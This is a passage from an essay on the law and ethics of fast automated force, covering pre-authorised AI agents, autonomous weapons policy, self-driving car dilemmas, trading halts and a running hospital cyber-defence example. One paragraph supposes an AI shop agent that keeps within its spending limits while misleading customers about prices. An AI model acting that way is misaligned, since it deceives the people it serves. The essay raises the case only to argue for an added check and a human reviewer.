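*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents in business and government. A responsible person writes limits into an electronic legal instrument, and a separate program checks every proposed act against those limits before it happens. The program can allow the act, refuse it or, where the rules leave the matter open, send it to the responsible person. The paper calls this "judgment written in advance" and compares it to an investor setting the prices at which shares are to be bought and sold, since a trade that a computer later makes at those prices is still the investor's.

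Some proponents of this view accept that written limits can leave out something important. An agent that runs an online shop might obey a spending limit and deal only with approved partners while misleading its customers about prices. They propose that another program check each act against a standard in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading customers, and send doubtful cases to a person. A separate component could learn from that person's past decisions, but it could only narrow the agent's powers.

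This caution suits a shop, where a refused sale usually does little harm, but in an emergency refusing to act can be the worst mistake. Sending the case to a person doesn't help when the person needs 5 seconds and the malware needs 2. A pre-authorisation for emergencies must therefore also specify what the system will do in doubtful cases. Blycha and colleagues have yet to measure how much their safeguards reduce unlawful acts, though they plan to do so in simulations.

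### Standing orders in the American military

Armed forces have long given this kind of permission. The American standing rules of engagement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 direct unit commanders to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and commanders need not ask headquarters first. But the rules rely on a person to recognise hostile intent, whereas an automatic gun needs a description its sensors can check, such as speed, height and heading.

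The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a human operator as always "in the loop" under the directive. That is misleading, because all the human judgement may come before the weapon starts operating.

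The directive has several features of a good pre-authorisation. A weapon must complete each engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

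Some defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need this senior review. A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that it overwhelms the defenders. The exemption covers weapons that protect staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. These weapons may target only objects, and an operator must be able to stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still have to go through testing and legal review. The department thus requires less high-level approval where time is shortest but limits what the weapon may shoot at, an arrangement Kleczkowska would probably support.

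Two other provisions raise more serious problems for this view. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, although a military program that defends a network has even less time than most weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, so a shortage of time before deployment can reduce the deliberation that was supposed to make up for the shortage of time when the weapon is used.

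That risk has become more pressing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review, which puts the policy on a fixed cycle for the first time. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes another aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and the update may change any of the rules of January 2023.

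Shorter testing would be a particular problem for this view. If the deliberation takes place during design and testing, rushing the tests also rushes the decision about every later use of the weapon.

### What the programmer knew

Courts have already had to look for a human decision behind a program's split-second act. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2, one of the traders, used a program that would offer to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange had too few orders to show a market price.

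In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its exchange off from outside price data and left it with few orders. Quoine's system then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed ether, which meant buying ether for them at whatever price was available. It bought at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

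Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake. The law can release a person from a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority looked instead at the state of mind of the man who wrote B2C2's program, and asked whether he had chosen the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

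The case concerned money rather than force, but the judges' method can be applied to both. They treated the program as a person's means of carrying out his decision, and examined that decision. They were also willing to consider what the programmer knew up to the moment of the trades. Someone who wrote a rule in good faith but left it running after learning that it had started to misfire could not rely on his original good faith.

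This view should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the programs in Quoine were deterministic (they always gave the same output for the same input), so the programmer's intentions were a fairer guide to their behaviour than they would be for a system that learns and improvises. Second, Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the majority should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Any such trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so a judgement made in advance can lead to a result that nobody watching the trades would have accepted.

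### Cars that must choose whom to hit

Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of a car. If the car brakes, its two passengers will die. If it swerves, it will kill a woman on the pavement. A human driver would have no time to think, and few people would blame him whatever he did. But engineers at a car company can discuss the same choice years before it arises.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that deciding in advance makes programming a different kind of moral choice from a driver's. A driver makes one decision about one crash, more or less by instinct, while programmers choose a policy for many possible crashes and can consult other people. The programmers have to work with probabilities and consider who will be responsible for the results. Nyholm and Smids therefore think it is misleading to compare these cases to the trolley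 problem, as philosophers often do. In that problem, someone who can divert a runaway tram from five people to one knows exactly what each choice will do and can ignore questions of responsibility.

In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) asks which parts of the law of necessity could guide the programmers. He first distinguishes a justification from an excuse. A driver who swerves in terror may have an excuse, but a programmer does not act in terror, so a programmed swerve needs a justification. English and American law offers little help when the swerve means deliberately killing an innocent person. In the best-known case, from 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him and survive.

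Coca-Vila (2018), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, comes to a similar conclusion from the continental theory of justification. He rejects programs that simply minimise total harm, and looks instead at what each person had a right to before the danger arose. The woman on the pavement had a right to be left alone, so the passengers may not shift their bad luck on to her, even though there are two of them. The company could still program the car to swerve into a fence with no one near it, since a fence is worth less than a life.

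In 2017 a commission appointed by the German government published ethical rules for automated driving. It held that a decision in a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the actual situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. For that reason, it said, programmers cannot clearly standardise such decisions or make them ethically beyond question. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries but ruled out choosing between people by age, sex or health.

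The commission noted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can reach that conclusion afterwards by looking at the special circumstances, but it is hard to turn into a general rule beforehand. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had made a similar distinction in 2006. It struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board, but left open how the criminal law would treat someone who did so anyway.

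So people can authorise a justified act in advance, but not an excused one. An excuse forgives a particular person, and it makes no sense for a company to forgive its own car before the crash. This rules out programming the car to swerve on to the pavement, but not intercepting a missile. Programmers still have to choose, because a car that always brakes in its lane will kill people too, and its makers know this when they write the program.

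### No allowance for haste

Holmes and Lord Morris made allowances for people under sudden attack. A programmer who spent months writing a rule, well before it fired, was not under that pressure and can't expect the same leniency. The company also can't say that it had no time to consider milder responses, since it could have listed them in advance.

Programmers who had time to think can't claim the allowance for haste, but they should keep the protection against hindsight. Even with plenty of time, they may not have known how an attacker would behave, and a court should judge them on what they could reasonably have found out.

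The person who switches the system on may have less time to decide than the people who built it. A ship's captain who activates an automatic gun when a missile is 30 seconds away is in a hurry in the ordinary sense. A court should make the usual allowance for the captain's choice, but that allowance does not extend to the gun's designers.

The stricter test should apply to anyone who had time to plan, whether or not they used it. Otherwise the law would penalize planning, because a company that wrote careful rules would be judged more strictly than one that left everything to a tired night technician who panicked. Both companies had the same months to prepare, and a court can ask the second why it didn't use them. The stricter test need not be the one in some driving standards, which compare an automated car with the reaction time of a careful human driver.

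### An order for the hospital

A pre-authorisation is worth little if it only tells a system to respond appropriately to threats, because the person who signs it can't tell what she is permitting. A valid one would have to settle at least these points:

- The target, in terms that the system can measure, and anything that it must leave alone.
- The place, which may be a stretch of sea or a particular computer network.
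- The duration, both of each action and of the permission itself.
- The force, including the strongest measure allowed and any milder ones that come first.
- The stopping conditions, and what the system does once it has stopped.

Someone with authority to give the permission must also sign it, after seeing the test results. A short order for the hospital might read as follows.

> This order takes effect on 1 March and expires on 31 May, or earlier if anyone changes the detection software or urgent care comes to depend on the network. It applies when the program detects malware that will encrypt patient records in less than 5 seconds. The program must check the alarm for as long as it safely can. If the malware comes from a server on the attached list, the program may disable that server, as its owners have agreed in writing. In every other case, including doubtful ones, it must cut the hospital's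 own network and leave outside servers alone. Each cut lasts one hour unless an engineer changes this. After five cuts in a day, the network stays off until the duty manager restores it. The program must record what it detected and what it did, and the chief executive must review the records every month.

The 5-second limit keeps the program out of any case a person could handle. The hospital averages about one alarm a day, so five cuts would suggest that the attackers or the software had changed in a way not foreseen in the order.

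The rule about outside servers reflects a limit on the hospital's authority. Its chief executive can decide to switch off the hospital's own network, but she can't make it lawful to damage a stranger's computer by signing off on it. She could record why she thought the damage was necessary, but a court might not agree. Owners can give permission for their own machines, and a hospital could ask its regular suppliers to do so when they sign their contracts. Their consent would also fix the weakness in Devitt's comparison with medicine, because the people who bear the risk would have accepted it.

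Under this order, the hospital could lose nearly 400 hours of non-urgent care a year if few suppliers agree. The chief executive might then be tempted to let the program disable strangers' servers as well. If she did, she would sign knowing that about two innocent owners a year would suffer for it. A night technician who hit the wrong server could call it a mistake, but she could not, because she would have planned for that harm.

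## The view that a person must decide at the time

Supporters of the third view hold that force against people is justified only if a person judges the particular case close to the moment of acting. A commander who approved a type of target last month has judged only the type, and a man killed this morning may differ from it in a way that matters. Supporters of this view can accept that the chief executive signs her order without knowing whose server the program will disable, because the target is a computer.

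Some supporters want a person to approve each use of force. Others would accept a person who watches the system and can stop it. The difference matters most when the operator loses contact, because a weapon that needs approval then does not fire, while one that only allows a veto keeps shooting. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", which can mean either arrangement.

### How near is near enough?

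In her 2014 essay *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that law and ethics both require humans to make "near-time" decisions to kill. She wanted a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement after programming. In her view, a decision to kill requires conscience and common sense, which computers lack, and someone who can answer for it afterwards.

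Her requirement makes most sense where the facts can change between the decision and the strike. The user of an autonomous weapon can't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, therefore says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

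A commander can decide in advance to attack a radar station because it will still be a radar station in an hour. But a soldier can surrender in two seconds, and killing him after that is a crime. The law protects the wounded and the sick in the same way. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking these rules.

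Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of how close a decision is to a killing, though. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and few people complain that the officer who launched it decided too early, because he chose a particular building and knew something about it. Someone who switches on a sentry gun ten seconds before it picks out a man in the street has acted much closer in time to the killing, but may know nothing about the man. O'Connell's rule is easier to defend as a demand that the decision-maker know the particular case, which deciding late usually helps with but doesn't guarantee.

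### Judgement and dignity

In his 2012 article *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that killing someone is arbitrary unless it results from a considered and informed human decision. In his view, a machine can apply a rule but can't make that kind of decision, so people have a duty not to delegate it. He compared killing with a criminal trial. If a court replaced its judge with a program, it would wrong the defendant even if the program's verdicts were usually right, because it owes the defendant a hearing before someone who can understand the case.

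Most killing in war happens without the deliberation of a trial. A sentry who sees a figure running towards him in the dark has a second or two to decide, with little information and no time to think it over. If only a considered decision can justify killing, many ordinary acts of self-defence fail Asaro's test. If instinct is enough, Asaro must explain why a frightened person's instinct is better than a rule that careful people wrote in advance. The most likely answer is that even a frightened person may notice something the rule left out, such as that the running figure is a child. Experiments would be needed to show how often people manage this in a few seconds.

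The campaign group Stop Killer Robots objects in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) that an algorithm working on sensor data, instead of a soldier, determines whether to use force. On this dignity argument, the attack wrongs even a lawful target whom a soldier would have shot anyway, because nobody recognised him as a human being before he was killed. The argument therefore applies whether machines or soldiers make fewer mistakes.

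But soldiers have long killed people they never thought about individually. The law allows a gunner to shell a trench by its map reference without considering each man in it. Asaro could reply that the gunner at least decides to attack those men, in that place, on that day. This difference is real, but it matters little to the men being shelled.

If letting a machine choose when to fire would halve the number of civilians an army shot by mistake, someone who still opposed the machine on grounds of dignity would be accepting more civilian deaths so that a human could make the decision. The dignity argument gives a good reason to prefer a human decision when the results are about equal, but it seems too weak to support a ban if the machine would save many lives.

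### Someone who can hold back

A person can also refuse to do what the rules allow. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote about an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him and didn't, partly because of the trousers. (He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own lines.)

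The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost touch with Moscow, the air on board was hot and foul, and the explosions sounded like an attack. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla who was on board, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

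Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Some doubted that he ever gave the order, and Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after they had surfaced, when American aircraft fired their guns close by. Both accounts support the argument, because a program set to fire when attacked might well have classified the explosions or the gunfire as an attack, while an officer could consider whether the Americans were really trying to sink him.

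However, the captain, who by Orlov's account wanted to fire, was also human. It helped that a second officer had enough rank to object and that the two had time to talk, but a lone operator with three seconds has neither advantage. A program would not have been exhausted or angry, and one that never fired without a coded order from Moscow would have been safer than either officer.

Restraint is most valuable when a mistaken attack would be a catastrophe and waiting does little harm. Deciding whether to fire a nuclear torpedo is one of the clearest examples. A ship's crew with a missile eight seconds away is in nearly the opposite position, because firing at a false alarm may waste some ammunition, but not firing at a real missile may kill everyone on board.

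### Someone to answer for it

O'Connell's last reason, accountability, has become more pressing as armies have begun to use these weapons. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

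The operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. International criminal law generally requires intent, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Panama's delegate raised the same worry at a meeting in Geneva and argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible.

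A person who decides at the last moment may be hard to hold responsible, though. If he had two seconds, a court will make an allowance for haste that the people who planned the operation can't claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz ends by asking for enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the weapons, and neither would require a person to make the final decision to fire. The need for accountability is a good reason to make planners answer for what they set in motion, but a much weaker reason to think that someone must decide at the time.

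### Why missiles but not people

Many supporters of this view accept machines that shoot down missiles and shells automatically. The ICRC notes that armed forces mostly use them where no civilians are present and while an operator watches and can intervene. It would allow such weapons under restrictions, but would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence sets off or whose target description represents a person.

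There is a principled case for exempting missiles and shells from this requirement. They carry no one, so shooting one down doesn't kill anyone or violate anyone's dignity unless the wreckage falls on someone. They also can't surrender, so a judgement that one is a lawful target remains valid throughout its flight.

The ICRC, however, would let autonomous weapons attack "military objectives by nature", a category that includes crewed tanks and warships as well as missiles. If a machine violates a sentry's dignity by choosing to shoot him, it seems also to violate the dignity of 200 sailors by choosing to sink their ship. The notes to the ICRC (2021) position on autonomous weapons quote a concession, from a joint report with the Swedish research institute SIPRI, that the ethical concerns could extend to "inhabited military targets". The Patriot battery that brought down a British aircraft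 in 2003 killed the two men on board, although its operators thought they were intercepting a missile.

The ICRC includes tanks and warships because they are almost always lawful targets, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would also have ruled out the attack on the petrol station, since propane tanks do not meet that description.

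A line drawn for practical reasons can still be a good one, and this one is easy for soldiers to understand and lets inspectors compare it with the target descriptions in a weapon's software. But the practical case for it depends on what machines can currently do. If a machine could recognise a surrender more reliably than a tired young soldier, the practical case for banning machine attacks on people would weaken, and supporters would have to rely on the argument from dignity.

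### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. Under this draft, a person should assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself.

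Under the draft's provision on intervention, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a drone with a self-destruct timer would qualify even if nobody could call it back. Nothing in the draft requires a person to approve each strike. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In its September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also called for a ban on systems that target people, but accepted that this could wait for treaty negotiations.

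At the group's last session, delegates argued over word order. Israel objected that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control of a weapon in operation, and preferred "control and human judgment", which became the agreed wording. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye then stated that the phrase does not require constant direct control at every phase. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A few days later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

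The full conference of the treaty's members ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, in The News International, 2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the conference can act only by consensus. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. No general treaty on autonomous weapons therefore requires a person to decide at the time, and US policy in Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot.

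### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover weapons, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong.

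Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the weapons that O'Connell and Asaro worry about most. A stop button would also be of little use to a person who had only two seconds to find out what was happening.

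### Defence against fast attacks

The most serious objection to this view is that it would forbid defences that work. Singapore's delegate raised this objection in Geneva, during a debate over a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a human operator is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. A state that followed the proposal strictly would have to switch off its interceptors or let them fire too late.

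Supporters reply that their rule was always about people, and that a gun that shoots down missiles doesn't break it. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. They can control its effects by limiting where, when and at what it fires. A captain who switches on a gun against missiles over open sea has controlled its effects fairly well, even if he can't stop any particular shot.

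This is a good answer for missiles, but it brings the third view close to the second. The captain's decision is a pre-authorisation, and supporters of the third view accept it because they trust rules written in advance for targets that are easy to describe and can't change their status. Whether anyone could write a good enough rule for people remains in dispute.

The reply is also harder to defend when the fast attackers are people. Suppose a speedboat that may be full of explosives turns towards a warship and will reach it in four seconds. The man at the wheel may be an attacker or a fisherman whose steering has jammed. Supporters can say, often rightly, that sailors should have set up barriers and given warnings long before. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, goes further and suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous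 systems at human speed. But where none of these precautions was possible, a supporter has to accept that some defenders will die because of the rule. The rule may still be justified if it prevents more mistaken killings than it causes deaths, but nobody yet has the figures to show whether it does.

### A person's part in the hospital case

The hospital's target is a server, so the rule about force against people doesn't directly apply. But patients may depend on that server, since one of the two innocent owners a year could be a clinic that uses it to run its heart monitor alarms. The program has the server's address but no information about who relies on it, and nobody could find that out in 1.95 seconds.

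A captured server is more like the ICRC's bus than like a missile, because it may be serving both the attackers and a clinic. A supporter of this view should therefore want a person to decide before the program disables any outside server that might support patient care. The person needs 5 seconds, so the program could not disable such a server in time to save the records.

The program could still shut off the hospital's own network without asking anyone. The hospital's staff can find out beforehand what depends on the network, and an hour without non-urgent care is unlikely to endanger anyone's life. Requiring human approval even for this would let the malware encrypt the records 400 times a year and would not protect the patients' dignity. Once the network is off, an engineer has an hour to find the server's owner and telephone them.

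## The view that the machine must be made to wait

On the fourth view, the law should require designers to build in a delay wherever the danger allows time for one. A missile in flight allows very little, but many dangers would still be there a minute later, and a system responds to those in milliseconds only because its designers never built in a pause.

This view is less strict than the third because it requires only that someone have time to decide, not that a person make the decision. It applies to servers and share prices as well as to people.

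### Retreat and warning

In some situations, the law already requires people to gain time before they act. English common law expected a man caught in a sudden quarrel to back away as far as he safely could before killing his opponent, and the *Model Penal Code* keeps a version of this duty for deadly force. Retreating gives the attacker a chance to calm down and others a chance to step in. The defender usually gives up little, since he can still shoot if the attacker follows.

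Some American courts abandoned the duty to retreat in the nineteenth century. In Erwin v. State (1876), Ohio's highest court held that a "true man" who had done nothing wrong need not run from a murderous attacker. Florida wrote a similar rule into a statute in 2005, and other states copied it. Most states now let people stand their ground anywhere they have a right to be.

Defenders of these laws argue that flight is humiliating, that criminals shouldn't be able to drive people out of public places, and that a frightened person can't judge whether retreat is safe. A program can't feel humiliated, and it may be able to work out in a few milliseconds whether it can safely disconnect. The point about criminals still partly applies, because the hospital is entitled to use its own network and loses something by switching it off. On balance, a duty to retreat is easier to justify for a program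 than for a person.

Letting people stand their ground also seems to lead to more deaths. In 2013 the economists Cheng Cheng and Mark Hoekstra found that homicides rose by about 8 per cent in states that had strengthened the right to self-defence in this way, compared with states that hadn't. Some of the additional people killed may have been attackers. Burglary, robbery and aggravated assault did not fall, so the laws did not seem to deter crime.

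The demand that an attack cease, which Roscini discusses with reference to Boothby's *AI Warfare and the Law*, can similarly give states time. A program can send the demand almost instantly, but it is pointless unless the other side has time to obey. If the officers who could call off the attack need ten minutes to reach each other, a machine that fires one second after making the demand has given them no real warning.

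### A five-second minimum

The most specific proposal for weapons comes from Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation. In 2026 she proposed that Congress require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement that follows.

Her example is an intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea. A targeting system reports, with 94 per cent confidence, that an armed fast boat is closing on an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The officer has time to read the number but not to investigate the other 6 per cent. The radio signal that the system matched to the boat might have come from somewhere else, or the system's developers might never have trained it on that type of hull from that angle. The officer approves the strike without being able to check either possibility.

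The five-second rule would cover lethal decisions about people and about "platforms", meaning vehicles, ships and aircraft, when time is not critical. Commanders could require longer waits, for instance where many civilians live nearby or the harm would be hard to reverse, and could waive the rule for operational need. The rule would exclude weapons that shoot down incoming munitions, since a grenade already in the air must be stopped before it lands. Viteznik chose five seconds because it lies between three and ten. Drivers need three seconds to begin to understand a situation when an automated car hands back control, and at ten seconds outdated position reports start to make identification in combat less reliable.

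She admits that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, American forces that must wait will be at a disadvantage. But she replies that these forces already put up with delays, because front-line units often lack computing power and receive their data late. The Aegis system, which defends American warships, takes seconds to go from detection to engagement, and its supervisors can step in during that time. She therefore considers a five-second wait a small burden.

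That seems right for a strike on a parked lorry. But the speedboat that will reach a warship in four seconds fits neither category well, because it has people on board, as the rule's intended targets do, yet the decision is time-critical. The captain would need a waiver before the boat turned, because there would be no time to grant one afterwards. If commanders issued waivers for every patrol in dangerous waters, the rule would mostly apply to crews who had time to wait anyway.

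Five seconds would not help the officer on the destroyer much either if she spent them rereading the same number. In that time she could notice that the boat was flying a fishing flag, but she could hardly investigate how the developers had trained the system.

### Trading halts and speed bumps

Financial markets have far more experience with compulsory delay. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' joint report, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to rise.

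The match with Viteznik's figure is a coincidence. Few traders could have thought anything through in five seconds, and the pause probably helped because it gave other people's orders time to arrive. It also applied only to the futures contract, so many individual shares kept falling, and some traded at one cent.

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded within weeks. According to its bulletin for investors, exchanges began a trial in June 2010 that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved sharply in the previous five. In 2012 the SEC approved a more refined system called "limit up-limit down". Computers set a price band around each share's reference price, which is usually its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band normally extends 5 per cent either way. Nobody may trade outside the band, and if the market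 for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Share trading across the whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent before 3:25 in the afternoon, according to the magazine Financial Advisor.

The exchange IEX uses a much shorter delay. It sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Suppose an investor has left an order with IEX to buy at the midpoint of the best prices on other exchanges. Without the delay, a very fast trader might see those prices drop before IEX does and sell to the investor at the old, higher price. The new prices don't go through the coil, so IEX can update the investor's order before the fast trader's order arrives.

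IEX's 350-microsecond delay is too short for a person to think. It lets a slightly slower computer catch up with a slightly faster one. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it had to decide whether prices behind this speed bump were still "immediately" available, as its rules required. It concluded that a deliberate delay could be too small to matter, and its staff set the limit at one millisecond.

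### The morning of 24 August 2015

The new trading pauses faced a severe test on a Monday morning in August 2015, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 1,000 points in the first few minutes of trading after worries about China's economy had spread to other markets. Exchanges imposed 1,278 five-minute pauses that day, according to Financial Advisor, which attributes the figures to the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. That exchange usually had fewer than ten. One exchange, NYSE Arca, accounted for 999 of the day's pauses.

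Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an SEC commissioner's estimate that funds were paused more than 1,000 times, about 85 per cent of the day's total. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

Another safeguard seems to have made this worse. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports the SEC's finding that nearly half of the shares held by the funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of rules designed to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. Traders price a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. With many of those prices missing, fund prices plunged and set off the pauses.

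The missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that holds only shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange also swung violently. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the pauses came after trading surged and the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back. Trading was more likely to pause in funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 and less likely to pause in heavily traded funds.

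ICI, the trade body for American investment funds, argued that the price bands had worked and that flaws in other trading rules were responsible. It had an obvious interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the heads of two exchange companies agreed. According to Fortune (2016), the SEC extended the trial of the bands for another year and changed how exchanges set some reference prices at the start of the day, to prevent pauses unrelated to real volatility.

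The trouble that morning shows a risk of slowing machines down. A machine that stops also stops supplying information that other machines may be relying on. The designers of a pause have to find out which machines rely on that information before they switch the pause on.

### A quick step that someone can undo

Many supporters of delay would let a machine act at once if its first step is reversible. The machine would take a holding action, and a person would then decide whether to do anything permanent.

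Courts work this way when they are short of time. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant would suffer irreparable harm before a hearing. The order normally lapses within 14 days, and the applicant usually has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Similarly, under the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures, a state should, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume its obligations afterwards.

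Computer security also uses forced delays. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories described a "throttle" that limits how often a computer may contact machines it hasn't recently dealt with. Ordinary users rarely contact more than about one new machine a second, whereas a fast-spreading virus tries hundreds. The throttle puts the excess connections in a queue, which delays a legitimate program by a few seconds but slows a virus drastically. The virus also makes the queue grow, which reveals the infection.

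Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), would apply similar restraint to swarms of armed drones. Suppose a swarm is patrolling a disputed border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it, and the swarm calculates that the missile will destroy between 5 and 10 per cent of its drones. Leys would let the drones dodge but forbid them to fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. A swarm can lose a few drones and keep operating, so waiting does little military harm. It also gives the army proof that the attack was real, a measure of the damage to guide its response, and more time for a person to take over.

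Leys adds a safeguard for drones and unmanned submarines that lose contact with their commanders. If, say, 72 hours pass without confirmation that the fighting continues, the machine returns to a defensive setting and stops searching for targets. It may still fire if doing so meets the strict test from the Caroline affair.

In all these arrangements, a machine or a hurried judge takes the first step, so supporters of the fourth view still need rules written in advance. The rules can be rougher than those the second view requires, because a person can correct a mistaken hold. But whether a step is reversible depends on who it affects. An engineer can reconnect a network in an hour, but a patient who missed a scan during that hour may not get another until next month.

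### Thirty-five seconds to stop

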